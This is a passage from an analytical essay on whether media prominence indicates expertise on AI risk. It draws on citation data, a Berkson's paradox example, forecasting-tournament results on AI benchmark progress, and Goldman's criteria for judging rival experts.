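| 224 in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The contrarians' overall lead of 49 per cent therefore came mostly from blogs and smaller outlets, and from business people and politicians who had published no climate research. Among published researchers in the mainstream press, the scientists were 38 per cent ahead. This gives the optimistic view some support, since outlets with professional editors did better at finding people with scientific standing.

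They did not do so in proportion to that standing. The 224 scientists had 992,206 citations and the 224 contrarians had 130,833, so the contrarians still appeared in about five and a half times as many mainstream articles per citation:

(1,619 / 130,833) ÷ (2,235 / 992,206) ≈ 5.5

Editors have no duty to allocate coverage by citation count, and some of these articles mentioned contrarians only to dismiss their claims. The way Petersen and colleagues chose the groups also affects the result. They chose scientists by their citations, and chose contrarians from speakers at a think tank's conferences, a contrarian report's lead authors and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. Public activity helps people get onto those lists, so the contrarians started with an advantage in visibility.

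The figures for the scientists alone avoid that problem. The 386 scientists appeared in an average of 57.5 articles each, but half appeared in five or fewer, even though they were the most cited people in a subject that was constantly in the news. The Reuters Institute's study of AI academics similarly found no significant relation between citations and news mentions.

Citations are a better guide to competence in climate science than they would be in AI risk, because climate scientists agree on the main question and have the evidence to support their answer. Where researchers disagree, a person's citation count may partly reflect how many people share his or her view.

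### When fame is evidence of knowledge

Posner found a positive relation across his whole list but a negative one at the top. A made-up example shows how fame can be a good sign of knowledge in general but a poor one among the most famous people.

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to comment on AI risk. Of these, 20 per cent are competent and 20 per cent are quotable, meaning that they can give short, vivid, usable statements. The two traits are independent, so 40 people have both. The media feature anyone who has either:

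200 + 200 − 40 = 360 people

All 200 competent people are among the 360, so 56 per cent of those featured are competent, compared with 20 per cent of the 1,000. Someone who knows only that a person has been on television is right to think better of that person's competence. But viewers also see how well the guest talks, and that changes the answer:

| Group | People | Competent | Share competent |
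|---|---|---|---|
| Quotable, all featured | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Featured but not quotable | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Not featured | 640 | 0 | 0% |

A dull guest must have been invited for their knowledge, but a vivid guest might have been invited just for being vivid, and is no likelier to be competent than a person picked at random from the 1,000. Vivid people on television are therefore less likely to be competent than dull ones, even though 20 per cent of vivid people in the wider group are competent, the same as everyone else. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox.

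Now suppose the media select only for quotability. They feature 200 people, of whom 40 are competent. That is 20 per cent again, so visibility is no evidence of competence at all. Real editors are probably somewhere in between. If they also manage to spot a quarter of the 160 competent people who aren't quotable, the share is

(40 + 40) / (200 + 40) ≈ 33%

These figures count everyone who appears at all, but audiences mostly hear the people who appear often. Go back to the case in which the media feature anyone with either trait, and give each quotable person ten times as much airtime as each of the others. Competent people then get

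(40 × 10 + 160) / (200 × 10 + 160) ≈ 26%

of the airtime, although they are still 56 per cent of the guests. Fame in the sense of having appeared somewhere can therefore be decent evidence of knowledge even when being one of the most familiar faces is almost none.

The most doubtful assumption is that competence and quotability are independent. People who understand a subject often explain it better. Suppose 40 per cent of competent people are quotable, but only 15 per cent of the rest. There are still 200 quotable people, but 80 of them are competent. Even if the media chose people only for quotability, 40 per cent of those featured would be competent, twice the share among the 1,000. How strongly fame indicates competence therefore depends partly on how much harder it is to speak well about AI risk without understanding it.

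### What could a test of AI commentators measure?

A researcher replacing these invented numbers with real ones would need a measure of competence that doesn't depend on fame. Research output is the easiest to collect, but it would mostly reflect work on building AI. In Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A citation count that ranked those experts highest would measure the wrong kind of knowledge, though they could still be right about the risk.

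Specialists could rate one another instead. They can recognise a colleague who has read the literature and thinks carefully, even one who has published few papers. But each side might rate its own people highly, and raters who don't know someone's work may rely on reputation, as academics and lawyers did when they rated American law schools.

Judges could also grade arguments from transcripts with the names removed. They could check whether speakers answer the strongest objection, state the conditions their forecast depends on and get the technical facts right. This test comes closest to what a listener needs. But the judges would have to know the subject, and they would probably be more forgiving of arguments for conclusions they already accept. A researcher could reduce this bias by using judges from both sides and counting only the faults they agree on.

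Forecasting scores depend least on anyone's opinion, because they compare predictions with what happened. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, a Hamilton College class project by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, shows how to apply them to people in the media. The students listed 56 widely read American columnists and frequent guests on Sunday talk shows, drew names at random, and looked for predictions made between September 2007 and December 2008. They rated how sure each prediction sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, then recorded whether the event had happened. Paul Krugman and Nancy Pelosi were among those who did better than a coin flip, while Cal Thomas and Lindsey Graham were often wrong.

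The same method would work for AI podcasts, many of which have transcripts. But everyone in the students' sample was already prominent, so it can't show whether prominent people do better than obscure ones. Ranking individuals also takes many forecasts, and the students required only five testable predictions per person. Suppose one commentator is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. After 20 yes-or-no predictions each, the better one should be ahead by two, but the standard deviation of that gap, a measure of how much luck moves it, is

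√(20 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = √9 = 3

Each commentator would have to make about 200 predictions before the expected lead, which would then be 20, was roughly twice as large as the part due to luck. Few have made that many checkable predictions about AI. Comparing large groups of famous and unknown people would be more practical, but researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions, because unknown people seldom make predictions in public. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel of 339 experts who forecast AI developments roughly every month. Researchers could compare the experts' scores with how often each appears in the news.

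### The forecasting tournament

The same institute has already tested whether accurate forecasters hold particular views on catastrophe. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting competitions, and the others were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

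The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Debate did little to narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute later chose 22 people because they disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the unworried ones, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

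Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-term questions, so their records give little reason to favor either side's long-term view. This comparison, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue.

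On AI they were not equal. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
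| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios gives a sense of how strongly these results favour the specialists:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

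The four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models underlies all of them. If they were, a factor of 65 would be strong evidence, but the true weight is probably closer to that of a single result, which favours the specialists by a factor of two to four.

As Patel pointed out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, AI went on to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026, and these are far harder than anything at the Olympiad. Forecasters who gave a gold-level result by 2025 a 2.3 per cent chance had therefore underestimated the whole trend as well as how soon AI would reach that level.

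A separate test showed a similar pattern. From 2021 to 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI would score on benchmarks such as MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own predictions and the combined forecast from users of the website Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

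The specialists worried more about extinction and expected faster progress, but the tournament's results on climate technology are a reason for caution before concluding that they were right about AI in general. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. People who work on a technology may simply expect it to advance quickly, which would explain why they looked right about AI but were too optimistic about hydrogen.

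The institute also checked whether participants who gave higher estimates of long-term risks were more or less accurate in their short-term forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, so the comparison could have missed a connection limited to AI forecasts. More evidence will come in 2030, when further questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

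The median forecast of the tournament's participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The tournament's clearest lesson for journalists is that they should usually report the median of many forecasts rather than the forecast of one impressive forecaster.

### Choosing between two experts

Listeners rarely have a tournament to consult. Goldman meant his five tests for someone who must choose between rival experts. Patel brought together two such experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, on November 27, 2026, for the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

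Media exposure can help people judge experts, mostly by letting them hear the experts' arguments. Goldman points out that even listeners who can't judge the technical claims in a debate get some evidence of who knows more if one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer. A long debate allows this comparison, but separate interviews don't, because nobody puts one guest's objections to the other. But exposure also gives experts practice, so someone on a twentieth podcast will answer more smoothly than on the first, even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

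Media exposure weakens agreement more than any other test of expertise. Guests on AI podcasts read one another's essays and hear one another's interviews, so agreement among several of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one, as with the followers of the guru Goldman imagines. Surveys of researchers are better evidence of agreement, though their respondents influence one another too.

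Goldman's test of appraisals relies on people who can judge an expert's work, such as the examiners who award a degree. Fame adds appraisals from people who can't, such as a magazine's editors, and these can crowd out the better ones. Kokotajlo's place on a TIME list adds little for a listener who already knows that he has experience working on governance at OpenAI.

Reporters can help with the test of bias by finding out who pays an expert and what shares the expert owns. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Fame can also create bias. Goldman's example is an expert witness who regularly testifies for the defence and needs to keep a reputation for doing it well. A commentator who has built an audience by predicting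 doom, or by mocking people who do, has a similar reason not to change their mind.

Media exposure mostly makes track records easier to check, because broadcasts and transcripts preserve what people said and when. The dated claims in *AI 2027* are useful for this, especially the detailed ones. As Goldman notes, a correct answer means more when there were many possible answers than when a guess had an even chance of being right. The danger is that the media remember the successes, and Denrell and Fang showed how misleading one spectacular success can be.

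Kokotajlo and Erdil also estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If Kokotajlo's estimate is rounded down to 50 per cent and Erdil's is taken as 20 per cent, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo by a factor of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and no explosion would favour Erdil by a factor of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Either result would be a modest reason to trust one man's sense of timing more than the other's. The tournament suggests that a good short-term record is little help in judging whether such an AI would kill people, so the listener would have to go back to the arguments.
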